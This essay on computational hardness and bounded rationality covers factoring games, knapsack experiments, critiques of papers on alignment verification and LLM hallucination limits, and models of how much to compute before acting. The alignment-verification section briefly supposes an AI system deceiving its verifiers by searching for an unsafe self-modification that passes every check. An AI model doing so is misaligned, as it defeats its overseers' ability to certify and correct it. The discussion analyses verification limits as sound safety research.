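About 77% of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so if you are given a random number and need only one prime factor, you can usually find one in your head. An opponent who wanted to make factoring hard would instead multiply two large primes, which they can find quickly, and give you the product.

An agent that does well on average can do very badly against an opponent who knows its weaknesses. But the opponent has limited computing power too. If a problem has a few very hard instances that nobody knows how to find, the opponent can't use them. The opponent needs a quick way to produce instances that are hard to solve.

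*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam 2009) made this precise with a game. Alice sends Bob a whole number greater than 1, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. The winner gets a payoff of 2 and the loser gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob will always win, since the correct list of factors is one of his possible replies. Bob can win in the same sense that Howard-Snyder can beat Karpov. In practice, most people would expect Alice to win.

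Fortnow and Santhanam reduce each player's payoff by a tiny fraction for every step that the player's own computer takes. They object to a fixed time limit because, if the limit were 100 seconds, for example, Bob would lose everything if he needed 101. If Bob's discount rate is δ, a payoff of 2 after t steps is worth 2(1 − δ)ᵗ to him. The rate depends on both his patience and his computer. If the value of a payoff halves every second, the rate is about one in a million for a computer that takes a million steps a second, and about one in a trillion for one that takes a trillion.

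Suppose Bob has the faster computer, so that δ = 10⁻¹².

| Steps Bob needs to factor the number | Value to him of a payoff of 2 |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1.998 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.81 |
| 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.00 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00009 |

Bob can also give up immediately and take the loser's payoff of 1, so factoring is worth his while only if he can finish in fewer than about 690 billion steps. This limit comes from his own preferences and the speed of his computer.

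Alice has the slower computer, with a rate ε of one in a million. In Fortnow and Santhanam's strategy, she picks a random number whose length is roughly 1/ε divided by the logarithm of 1/ε, or about 50,000 binary digits. If she writes one digit per step, she loses about 5% of her payoff. The number will probably have some small factors, but they don't help Bob much because he has to find all the factors. No known method can completely factor a typical number of that length in anything like 690 billion steps.

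The theorems are about what happens as computers get faster and both discount rates approach zero. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if, in the limit, neither player could gain by switching to another fixed program. Fortnow and Santhanam also assume that Bob's rate is a fixed power of Alice's, δ = εᶜ, with c = 2 in the example. Bob's advantage over Alice can therefore be large, but only polynomial, which is what cryptographers usually assume about someone trying to break a code.

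Suppose Alice can draw numbers at random, in time proportional to their length, such that every polynomial-time algorithm's success rate at factoring them falls towards zero as the numbers get longer. Then, for every c of at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends one of these numbers and Bob gives up at once, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. To get Bob noticeably more than 1, another program would have to factor a substantial share of her numbers quickly, which the assumption rules out.

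Suppose that for every such way of drawing numbers, some polynomial-time algorithm factors nearly all of them. Then, if c is large enough, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every equilibrium. This holds even if factoring is hard in the worst case, because Alice would know that hard-to-factor numbers exist but would have no quick way to produce one.

Fortnow and Santhanam point out that even if factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Bob wins. Alice sends the number 2, and Bob uses a program that would factor any number by brute force, however long it took. Alice can't gain by sending a harder number, because his program would factor that too. This equilibrium depends on Bob being willing to run the program on a hard number, which would ruin him. They reply that Alice moves first and can steer the game to the equilibrium she prefers.

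The other complication is that Bob could use a look-up table. If he may use a different program for each discount rate, he can choose one that already contains every number Alice might send, along with its factors, and always win. But for numbers with 50,000 binary digits, the table could need up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Bob's winning program exists, just as for any given 400-digit number there is a program that prints its factors, but he has no way to obtain it.

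Nobody has proved that factoring is hard on average, so Alice's advantage is itself only a well-supported conjecture.

### People packing knapsacks

The factoring game is a mathematical example, so it doesn't show whether computational hardness is relevant to how people think. Researchers have studied this question with the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which you choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

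Suppose the weight limit is 10 kilograms. You have a 6-kilogram item worth £60 and two 5-kilogram items worth £45 each. An obvious method is to start with the item with the most value per kilogram and keep adding whatever fits. You would take the £60 item and have no room for either of the others, even though those two would fit together and are worth £90.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Murawski and Bossaerts gave a small group of volunteers several instances of this problem on a computer. They measured an instance's difficulty by how many items you must choose correctly before the obvious method will complete the best selection. In the example above that number is one, because once you have packed one £45 item, the method adds the other.

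The volunteers found the best selection less often on harder instances. Only a minority found it, often quickly, and they seemed not to realise they had, since they went on trying alternatives. Like the courier looking for the shortest round, they had no quick way to confirm that there was nothing better. Murawski and Bossaerts also found that people kept working long after extra effort had stopped improving their results. Measured by the value they packed, people did better on the harder instances, so missing the best selection didn't always lose them much value.

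Franco, Yadav and colleagues (2021) wanted a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on any particular method of solving the problem. In *Generic Properties of a Computational Task Predict Human Effort and Performance*, they asked people either to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit or to say whether any such set reached a target value. The answer to the second question is almost certainly yes if the target is very low and almost certainly no if it is very high. The difficult instances tend to lie in between, where a random instance is about equally likely to have either answer. Computers take longer on these instances, and people gave worse answers on them despite spending more time.

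Both experiments used instances so small that a computer could check every selection (a dozen items allow only 4,096). They are evidence that the difficulty of the particular instance affects people. NP-hardness can't explain that effect, because it is a property of the knapsack problem as a whole. The experiments don't show how people would do with a thousand items, or with a real decision where nobody has listed the weights and values.

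### The paperclip maximiser and the number of possible plans

Several recent papers argue that computational hardness makes some kind of AI system, or some guarantee about one, impossible. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes such an argument about the superintelligent paperclip maximiser. He notes that a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ or about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, and that there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. He argues that an agent guided only by a utility function would have to evaluate all such sequences, and so would never manage to pursue broad aims such as gaining power or removing every obstacle to paperclip production.

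A problem isn't hard just because it has many possible solutions. Sixty numbered cards can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways, but sorting them takes only about 300 comparisons. If your goal is to write the 500-word answer with the most letters, you can repeat the longest word in the dictionary 500 times without considering the other 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Heylighen would need to show that pursuing paperclips has no similar structure that lets an agent skip most of the options.

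Heylighen's argument would also need the agent to insist on an exact optimum. Chess programs play extremely well without examining every possible game, and Heylighen lists chess among the problems on which more computing power greatly improves performance. He agrees that rules of thumb avoid the explosion of possibilities, but he objects that an agent can only have good ones if it has many values besides its main goal. He argues that to tell whether a step goes in the right direction, the agent needs some local sense of what is good, which animals get from evolution and language models get from human writing.

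This part of Heylighen's argument seems to confuse what an agent wants for its own sake with what it uses as a guide. A chess player learns that losing her queen is usually bad. She can follow this rule while caring only about winning, and she will give up the queen when doing so leads to checkmate. A paperclip agent could similarly learn that letting its machines rust is usually bad. Heylighen is right that no agent could remove every possible obstacle to its plans, from termites to sunspots, but a factory that deals with the ten most likely ones will still make a lot of paperclips.

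The argument shows that no agent could calculate the best plan in a world like ours, as Taylor also says, but it doesn't show that an agent would do badly. Heylighen argues separately that societies, markets and the weather are too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. That may well limit what any agent can achieve, but the limit would come from missing information rather than hard computation.

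### Checking whether an AI system is safe

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) ask whether a program could check that an AI model is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They assume that the designers already have a judge, a program that can determine whether any given output is acceptable for its input. They prove that no program can determine, for every model, whether all its outputs would pass the judge.

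The proof resembles Turing's. If such a verifier existed, someone could build a model that runs it on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The result is also a case of Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

This claim covers an infinite family of models, and Melo and colleagues draw no conclusion about any particular one. They stress the word "arbitrary". A developer doesn't have to use an arbitrary model, and can build one from parts that provably work, combined in ways that provably keep them working.

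Melo and colleagues also discuss a neural network that always finishes and takes inputs of L bits. The question is decidable because one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but an input of 100 characters at 8 bits each has about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible values. They suggest running the judge on each output as the network produces it, and replacing any output that fails with a harmless default. The judge then has to handle only the input at hand. The method needs a network and a judge that always finish. If the network runs in a loop, as it does when it controls an agent, they propose a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps.

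They conclude no more than their theorem supports, and they acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses similar theorems to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can build an AI system that is both truly general and persistently certifiable as safe. One of his arguments is that no verifier can be sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and tractable all at once. The verification problem is undecidable if the verifier has to cover all possible finite hardware. For one fixed finite system, it is decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for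 every problem in PSPACE.

He notes that this makes only some safety requirements intractable. To conclude anything about the system a company wants to deploy, he would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. His chess example has the same gap. He says that ordinary chess is finite but intractable, citing a result about chess on boards of every size. That general result implies nothing about the usual eight-by-eight board, which is a single instance. Chess on that board is hard to solve because it has around 10⁴⁴ positions and nobody has found a shortcut.

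A developer can also use an incomplete safety check. If it deploys only systems that pass a sound and fast check, it will reject some safe systems, but it won't deploy an unsafe one. How restrictive this is depends on how many useful systems pass, which can't be determined from a theorem about the worst case.

Gumbau Mezquita's other main argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this doesn't follow. Count a program as safe if it always returns a number at least as large as its input, and suppose each program rewrites itself according to what it returns for 0. If that number is even, the new version returns 2 more than the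 old one for every input. If it is odd, the new version always returns 0, which is unsafe. This rule turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, and it meets the conditions of his theorem. But a program that starts by returning its input unchanged will return its input plus 2 after one rewrite, plus 4 after two, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a two-line proof shows that it will always be safe.

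Such a program is nothing like a general intelligence, and we may be far from able to prove that a real self-modifying AI system will stay safe. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so the reason we couldn't prove it would have to come from facts about that system.

The argument would be stronger if someone were choosing the hard cases. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any honest verifier with limited resources, some unsafe sequence of self-modifications would pass every check. Developers could avoid such sequences if they alone made the choice, but an AI system trying to deceive its verifiers might search for one. The proof doesn't show whether the system could find one, which would depend on its abilities and its knowledge of the verifier.

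### Language models and tasks that take too many steps

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that the amount of computation a model does puts a low limit on what it can accomplish. For a text of N tokens, the model performs about N² × d operations, where d is the number of numerical values it uses to represent each token. They found that a small Llama model always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, whether the input asks for an explanation of renewable energy or poses a puzzle about squares. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes around n³ steps or more, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate", or make something up.

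Sikka and Sikka's proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that computers can solve some problems only if they are given more time. It follows that some tasks are too hard for a given number of steps. The theorem doesn't identify which everyday tasks these are, or how often a model that runs out of steps will be wrong. An error that must occur on some inputs may still be very rare, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests. Sikka and Sikka partly avoid this problem by also counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task properly.

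One of their examples is multiplying two tables of n × n numbers, which takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. But a prompt that spells out both tables has to contain 2n² numbers. If n is 100, the prompt is at least 20,000 tokens long, so N² is 400 million, while the multiplication takes only a million steps. The task therefore fits comfortably within their own limit. (A model may still get it wrong, because having enough operations isn't the same as using them for the right purpose.)

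The limit applies to each token rather than to the whole answer, so a model that writes a thousand tokens does the calculation a thousand times. Sikka and Sikka don't believe that "reasoning" models, which write long notes before they answer, escape the problem. One of their reasons is that each step is still limited, but each step of a Turing machine is limited too, and a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm if it takes enough steps. Their better reason is that the notes are often too short for the number of steps a task needs. This depends on the size of the task and the length of the notes, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on what these models can compute.

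They also argue that one model can't check another's work, because checking is often as hard as doing. But checking is sometimes much easier, as it was for Cole's audience. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product of the two tables in about n² steps by testing it on random numbers. A wrong product passes a single test at most half the time, so it passes twenty tests less than once in a million.

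Sikka and Sikka's example of checking is to verify that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare, but only by ruling out bounds, heuristics and approximations. Bellman's method, which is exact, needs about 2²⁰ × 20², or 420 million, steps. An ordinary computer can do that in less than a second, and it is about 260 times fewer operations than the Llama model performs on its 17 tokens. With hundreds of cities, Bellman's method would also take too long, but experts used bounds to solve a tour of 85,900 points.

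The argument therefore applies only to tasks that are large, have no useful structure, cannot be broken into smaller steps and require exact answers. It establishes that such tasks exist for any system limited to a fixed number of operations, including a laptop or the person with ten seconds to factor 82,717.

Vishal Sikka seems to accept much of this. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* reports that he told Wired the limit applies to a "pure" language model and that people can build components around it that overcome the limit. Futurism also cites another paper, in which OpenAI researchers argue that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that abstains leaves the task undone without making anything up, so even a task that is far too hard for it doesn't force it to hallucinate. Futurism adds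 that popular chatbots rarely abstain.

Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* defends the paper by arguing that larger models and chains of agents raise the computational ceiling without removing it. But every computer has a ceiling, so people who want to use an agent need to know whether their tasks lie below it. The article is more convincing when it describes a practical risk, in which a system reviewing thousands of contracts meets one too complicated for it and produces a plausible answer with no sign of error. It recommends combining language models with conventional software, formal checks and human experts.

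*LLM Complexity* (2026) tested five language models, without access to other programs, on twelve tasks ranging from sorting a list to the NP-hard problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. The number of tokens the models wrote had little relation to the task's worst-case hardness. Token counts don't show how often the models were right, but they suggest that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how much work a model will put into a given list.

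*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared models with ordinary programs on the same tasks. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took the programs longer. They also did worse when they reasoned for longer, although harder tasks would produce that pattern even if the extra reasoning helped. The models were between 10,000 and 350,000 times slower than the programs and much less reliable. The programs solved these tasks quickly, so intractability doesn't explain the models' failures. An agent that can run such a program doesn't have to work through the task token by token.

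## Deciding how much to compute before acting

In the factoring game, Bob gives up because factoring Alice's number would cost him more than he could win. Standard expected utility theory can't justify this, because it assumes that calculation is free. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its modern form, raised the problem in 1967. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes Savage's example of a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, or whether that would produce a paradox.

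In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", as Halpern and Pass note in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011). Three years later the economist Herbert Simon, quoted in *Bounded Rationality*, called for an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

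In standard decision theory, an agent chooses an action. In Halpern and Pass's model, it chooses a program, and the program chooses the action. The program's input is whatever the agent knows when it has to act, such as a number it has to factor. The expected utility of a program M is

Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

The sum covers every state of the world s and every input t, and Pr(s, t) is the probability the agent assigns to each pair. O is the program's output, and C can measure its running time, its memory use, its length or how hard it was to think of. The utility u depends on both O and C. For example, suppose a guess would earn you £8 on average, while a calculation that costs £3 would earn you £10. If your utility is what you earn minus what you spend, guessing is better because it leaves you with £8 on average, while calculating leaves you with £7.

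Halpern and Pass let O and C depend on the state of the world because an agent may not know what a program will print or how long it will take. Mathematically, a fixed program and input give the same output and running time in every state, but decision theory represents an agent's uncertainty about them as uncertainty about which state is the real one.

Suppose someone asks you whether 82,717 is prime. It has factors in every logically possible state, so if you considered only those states, you would be certain that it isn't. To represent your doubt, the model in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) needs "impossible" states in which 82,717 is prime. If you think there is a 10% chance of this, these states have a total probability of 0.1. The model also allows states in which a program stops after a thousand steps when it really takes a million.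 Halpern, Pass and Seeman explain that we need such states, which contradict the laws of mathematics, to describe an agent whose mathematical beliefs may be mistaken. The idea comes from philosophers such as Jaakko Hintikka, who called them impossible possible worlds. Lipman describes thinking as eliminating them. For example, when you find the factor 181, you rule out every state in which 82,717 is prime.

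If you already know the number when you choose your program, the best program just prints the right answer, like Bob's look-up table. Impossible states also solve this problem, because they make you unsure which program that is, so choosing one is no better than guessing. Another solution is to have you choose a program before you see the number, so that a program that always prints the same answer will sometimes be wrong.

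The model takes the agent's probabilities as given, so we can't use it to judge whether 10% is a sensible probability for 82,717 being prime. But the impossible states needn't be arbitrary. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) shows that, under very weak conditions, we can derive a set of states from the preferences of an agent that doesn't know everything its knowledge implies, and describe the agent as maximising expected utility over them.

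### Betting on a prime

Halpern and Pass's main example is a bet on whether a number below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) is prime. You win $1,000 if you answer correctly, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and get $1 if you pass. They assume you have no computer, because a computer could easily find the answer.

If your preferred answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns you 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000 dollars on average. Passing earns $1, so guessing is better if p is greater than 50.05%. This threshold depends heavily on the prizes. In an example from Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a right answer earns only $2, but a wrong one still costs $1,000 and passing still earns $1. Guessing then earns 2p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is better than passing only if p is greater than about 99.9%.

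Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass on all but the simplest numbers. With a $1,000 prize, this could be an expensive mistake. *Number of primes <= 2^n*, in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 41,203,088,796 primes up to 2⁴⁰, about 3.7% of the numbers in that range. If every number is equally likely, answering "not prime" without looking at the number earns an average of 1,000 × 0.9625 − 1,000 × 0.0375, or about $925. With the $2 prize and the same $1,000 penalty for a wrong answer, this strategy loses about $36 on average.

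You could also try a few divisions before you answer, but this won't earn you any more money. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 usually finds a factor, and then you will say "not prime", as you would have done anyway. If you don't find one, the chance that the number is prime only rises to about 16%, so you will still say "not prime". By a standard estimate from number theory, "prime" becomes the better answer only when you have ruled out every prime factor up to about 1,800, which takes nearly 280 divisions, so stopping earlier is no better than doing none.

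A complete test would raise your average winnings from $925 to $1,000, so it is worth at most $75 to you. To confirm that a number close to 2⁴⁰ is prime, you would have to divide it by each of the 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. A computer could do this in a fraction of a second, but it would take you about 57 days on paper at one division a minute.

Now suppose an opponent picks the number and wants you to lose. If you always say "not prime", they will pick a prime and you will lose $1,000. If you toss a coin to choose your answer, you will break even on average whatever they pick. Without testing the number, you can't guarantee more than the $1 you get for passing. A few quick divisions won't help much, because the opponent can avoid numbers with small factors, as Alice could.

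| How the number is picked | Average earnings from always saying "not prime" | Best average you can count on without a test | Value of a free and reliable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely | $925 | $925 | $75 |
| A coin toss decides whether it is prime | $0 | $1 | $999 |
| An opponent who knows your strategy picks it | −$1,000 | $1 | $999 |

Halpern and Pass consider the coin-toss case in smaller units, with 10 for a right answer and 1 for passing. They estimate that learning a good algorithm would then be worth nearly 9. Not knowing the same mathematics can therefore reduce your payoff by a lot or very little, depending on where the question comes from.

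### Half a combination

Suppose a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000 to you. You think all of the numbers are equally likely. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell you the first 20. How much should you pay?

Decision theorists value information by how much it raises a decision-maker's expected utility. Halpern and Pass give the example of an investor who can buy a bond worth 1, or a stock that is worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock's expected utility is 2/3, so she buys the bond. If she could learn the stock's value first, she would buy the stock if it was worth 3 and the bond otherwise. Her expected utility would be 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3, so the information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

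This measure does not capture the value of the 20 digits, which reduce the number of combinations you might have to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰. If you can try one a second, the longest possible search falls from about 35,000 years to 12 days. The digits seem worthless by this measure because they give you no information about the secret, since each of the thousand numbers still has a probability of 1/1,000.

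Halpern and Pass can explain why the digits are valuable, because in their model you choose between programs, and the digits change how well the programs do. Suppose you have time to try only 2²⁰ combinations. Without the digits, your chance of opening the safe is 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million, so the best program is worth about 95 cents. With the digits, you are certain to open it, so the best program is worth $1,000,000, and you should be willing to pay up to about $999,999 for the digits.

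More generally, they define the value of computational information as

Σ Pr(q) × max EU(M | q) − max EU(M).

Here q stands for each thing you might learn, and each maximum is the expected utility of the best program M you could run, with or without the information. (If there are infinitely many programs, there may be no best one, so Halpern and Pass use the least upper bound instead.) The formula assumes that you can choose a new program after you learn q.

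The safe's combination is an ordinary fact about the world, so standard decision theory can also explain why the digits are valuable. If dialling a combination counts as an action, knowing some digits makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Another of Halpern and Pass's examples shows the difference more clearly. You have to guess a number between 1 and 100, and you get 100 if you are right. An informant sends you the product of two large primes and will tell you the number if you factor it. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, so if you had unlimited computation, talking to the informant would be worth 99. If factoring the product takes more computation than you can do, talking to the informant is worth almost nothing. Now suppose someone tells you one of the primes. You can find the other by division, so this is worth nearly 99 to you, but a logically omniscient agent would have learned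 nothing.

Halpern and Pass also use the effort of thinking to explain some apparently irrational habits. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new professors did. Comparing health plans takes effort, so someone who is fairly happy with their current plan may reasonably decide not to bother. This explanation is plausible, but it needs independent evidence of how much effort the comparison takes, because one can make almost any choice look rational by assuming a suitable amount of effort.

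### Four standards of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a rational agent might have to meet. The table shows what each would mean for an agent that plays chess against the clock.

| Standard | What the agent has to do | In a timed game of chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always take the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed | It would have to find the best move without spending any time on it |
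| Calculative rationality | Eventually produce the action that was best when it started thinking | It finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Carry out the best combination of calculation and action for each decision | It examines whichever lines of play lead to the best choice of move in the time available |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on its machine in the situations it will face | It plays as well as any program could on the same computer |

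Perfect and calculative rationality both leave out the time and computation that deliberation takes. In 1971, Good described "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret this as metalevel rationality, though they say Good may have had something broader in mind.

To be rational at the metalevel, an agent has to know what a calculation is worth. In 1989, Russell and Eric Wefald measured this by how much the calculation is expected to improve the agent's choice of action, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it. Suppose you are about to accept a job in Leeds that you value at 10. You value a job in York at 8 on average, but an hour of calculation would show that it is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. You would then take the York job if it was worth 14 and the Leeds job otherwise, for an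 average of 12. The calculation is worth 2, minus what you lose by spending the hour. If it could only show that the York job was worth 9 or 7, you would take the Leeds job either way and the hour would be wasted.

An agent that judges calculations one at a time can reject a series of them that is worth doing. In the bet on a prime, none of the first 280 or so divisions would change your answer by itself. If you looked only one division ahead, you would never start, even if a complete test cost $1 and raised your average winnings by $75. To avoid this mistake, you would have to compare long sequences of calculations, which are far more numerous than single ones. Russell and Subramanian warn that the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one. Simple approximations work well in practice, but they see no reason to think that these approximations are optimal.

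They prefer bounded optimality, which judges the agent's program instead of its individual calculations. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l earns on machine M in a range of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest V of all those M can run. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, only a tiny share of which play legal chess. At least one of them would do best in tournaments against human grandmasters, so the standard can be met, although nobody knows which program meets it.

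Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for some simple machines. In one example, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It can run several in a row, and when time is up, it uses the best result it has.

| Time available | A best program | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | The 2-second procedure | 0.2 |
| 6 seconds | The 5-second procedure | 0.5 |
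| 8 seconds | The 7-second procedure | 0.7 |
| Unknown, with every moment up to 10 seconds equally likely | The 5-second procedure | 0.25 |
| The same, on a machine that is twice as fast | The 7-second procedure | 0.455 |

With an unknown deadline, the 5-second procedure finishes in time with probability 1/2, so its expected value is 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 7-second procedure's expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On the faster machine, the 7-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds and has an expected value of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, compared with 0.375 for the 5-second procedure. The best program may therefore depend on which computer runs it.

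In one simulation, a machine reads the addresses on letters and has to sort each one before the next arrives. A well-chosen sequence of neural networks, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive speed of six letters a minute. This took no extra computing power, but the size of the gain depends on assumptions about how accuracy improves with time and how irregularly letters arrive.

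### Thinking about how long to think

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. Lipman (1991) imagines an agent who can take either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows the rule but not which option pays more. She could test the number, but she may not know how long that would take or whether her calculator can do it. She could buy a book of algorithms to help her choose a test, but she would first have to decide whether the book was worth buying. Each way of reducing her uncertainty is another option that she may be uncertain about, so it seems she could go on forever.

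Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show how this regress arises mathematically. Suppose an agent lacks the computing resources to find the policy π with the highest utility U(π). It could subtract a penalty C(π) for the computation needed to evaluate each policy, and maximise U(π) − C(π). But maximising this new function also takes computation, which the agent hasn't subtracted. They conclude that an agent can't fully take account of its own resources for reasoning.

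Bounded optimality avoids the regress because it ranks whole programs by their results. If a program spends one second deciding whether to run a seven-second procedure and then runs it, the answer arrives after eight seconds. The program's score, V, already reflects that delay, so the time spent deciding needs no separate penalty. A program that spent forever deciding how to decide would get a low score.

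Finding a good program could still take enormous effort, but a designer can do the work in advance and use the result for many decisions. A month spent improving a sorting machine is worthwhile if the machine then sorts a hundred million letters. This defence is less convincing when there is only one decision to make. If an agent only ever has to say whether one particular number is prime, finding the bounded-optimal program is as hard as answering the question. Halpern and Pass (2014) explicitly leave out the effort of working out which program is best. They say this is appropriate for agents with enough experience or theoretical knowledge to understand how the programs behave.

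Lipman's own answer is to describe the whole regress at once. His model starts with the actions available to an agent, then adds procedures for choosing between them, procedures for choosing between those procedures, and so on. He proves that if this process continues for long enough, it reaches a complete set of options, meaning one that already includes every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options. (The process may need to continue beyond all the finite levels, in a transfinite sequence.) The agent then chooses the option it thinks is best. It doesn't have to think through the levels, because they are part of how an economist builds the model.

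This answers Savage's worry that accounting for the effort of thinking would make a theory paradoxical. It helps the agent less, because the option that seems best to the agent may be bad, and the proof doesn't provide a practical way to find a better one.

In some cases, an agent can do well without deciding how long to think. Suppose it doesn't know when it will have to act, but has a good program for any fixed deadline. Russell and Subramanian suggest running the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another, and keeping the best result. If the real deadline turns out to be t, one of these programs was designed for a deadline between t and 2t, and its result should be at least as good as that of a program designed for t. Running it and all the shorter ones takes less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore do at least as well as if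 it had known the deadline. But it needs a signal when time is up. If every second of delay does some harm, the agent also needs a rule for when a result is good enough.

Ortega and colleagues go further and propose that the agent doesn't weigh how much computation it uses. It pursues its goal until something interrupts it, though to an observer it seems to have traded utility against computation. In a simple version of their model, the agent examines options at random until it finds one that is good enough. If one in a hundred is good enough, it will examine about a hundred on average, whether there are ten thousand options or ten billion. The method depends on good options not being too rare, so it wouldn't help the agent that wants the universe to hash to 0.

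An agent can't justify every calculation with a further calculation, so it has to start from some rule that it doesn't first evaluate. Some of these rules lead to much better results than others, and designers can compare them.

The same problem affects AI agents built on language models, since every extra token of reasoning takes time and money. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use among their recurring failures. He argues that operating systems can limit how much computing a program uses, but can't take into account how valuable the program's goal is or whether it is worth continuing. He proposes making resource budgets a basic part of how such agents work. Giving every task the same budget would be crude, because more reasoning is only useful if it might still change what the agent does.

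## Goals and best actions that no algorithm can compute

For some decision problems, no algorithm finds the best action in every case, however long it runs. A faster computer would let Bob factor longer numbers and let you test any number below 2⁴⁰ before betting on it, but it would not remove this limit. The limit can arise even when the agent's utility function is as simple as an amount of money, if the results of its actions depend on an undecidable family of questions. It can also arise because no algorithm computes the utility function itself.

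### Getting paid for answers about halting

Suppose someone gives you a computer program each day and somehow knows whether it will ever stop. You win £1 if you correctly say whether it will, and lose £1 if you are wrong or never answer. Your utility is the money you win, which is easy to add up. But by Turing's proof, any algorithm you use will fail on some program.

You can still do well by running each program for a million steps and saying "runs forever" if it hasn't stopped. You will be wrong only about programs that stop later. For Turing machines with five states and two symbols, a limit of 47,176,870 steps would make all your answers right. If computation is free, raising the limit never reduces your winnings, but no algorithm can compute how high the limit has to be for every program.

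The game has no best algorithm. Each algorithm gets at least one program wrong, so you could improve it by storing the right answer for that program in a table. If the i-th program comes up with probability 1/2ⁱ, a table with the right answers for the first twenty programs gives a success rate of at least 99.9999%. Longer tables bring the success rate closer to 100%, but no algorithm reaches it.

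In another version of the game, every program that stops prints either "left" or "right". You have to press a left or a right button, and both pay £1. If the program stops after t steps, the button it names pays an extra £1/2ᵗ. You can calculate what each button pays as accurately as you like by running the program for enough steps. For example, if it is still running after ten steps, the extra payment can't be more than about 0.05p. But no algorithm always picks the button that pays more, because a programmer could write a program that runs your algorithm to find out which button you will press, then prints the other one.

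In the button game, you can therefore get as close to the best payment as you like, even though you can't always choose the best action. If you press either button whenever the program hasn't stopped after ten steps, you lose at most 0.05p. This doesn't work in the halting game, where a wrong answer always leaves you £2 worse off than a right one.

### Planning without seeing where you are

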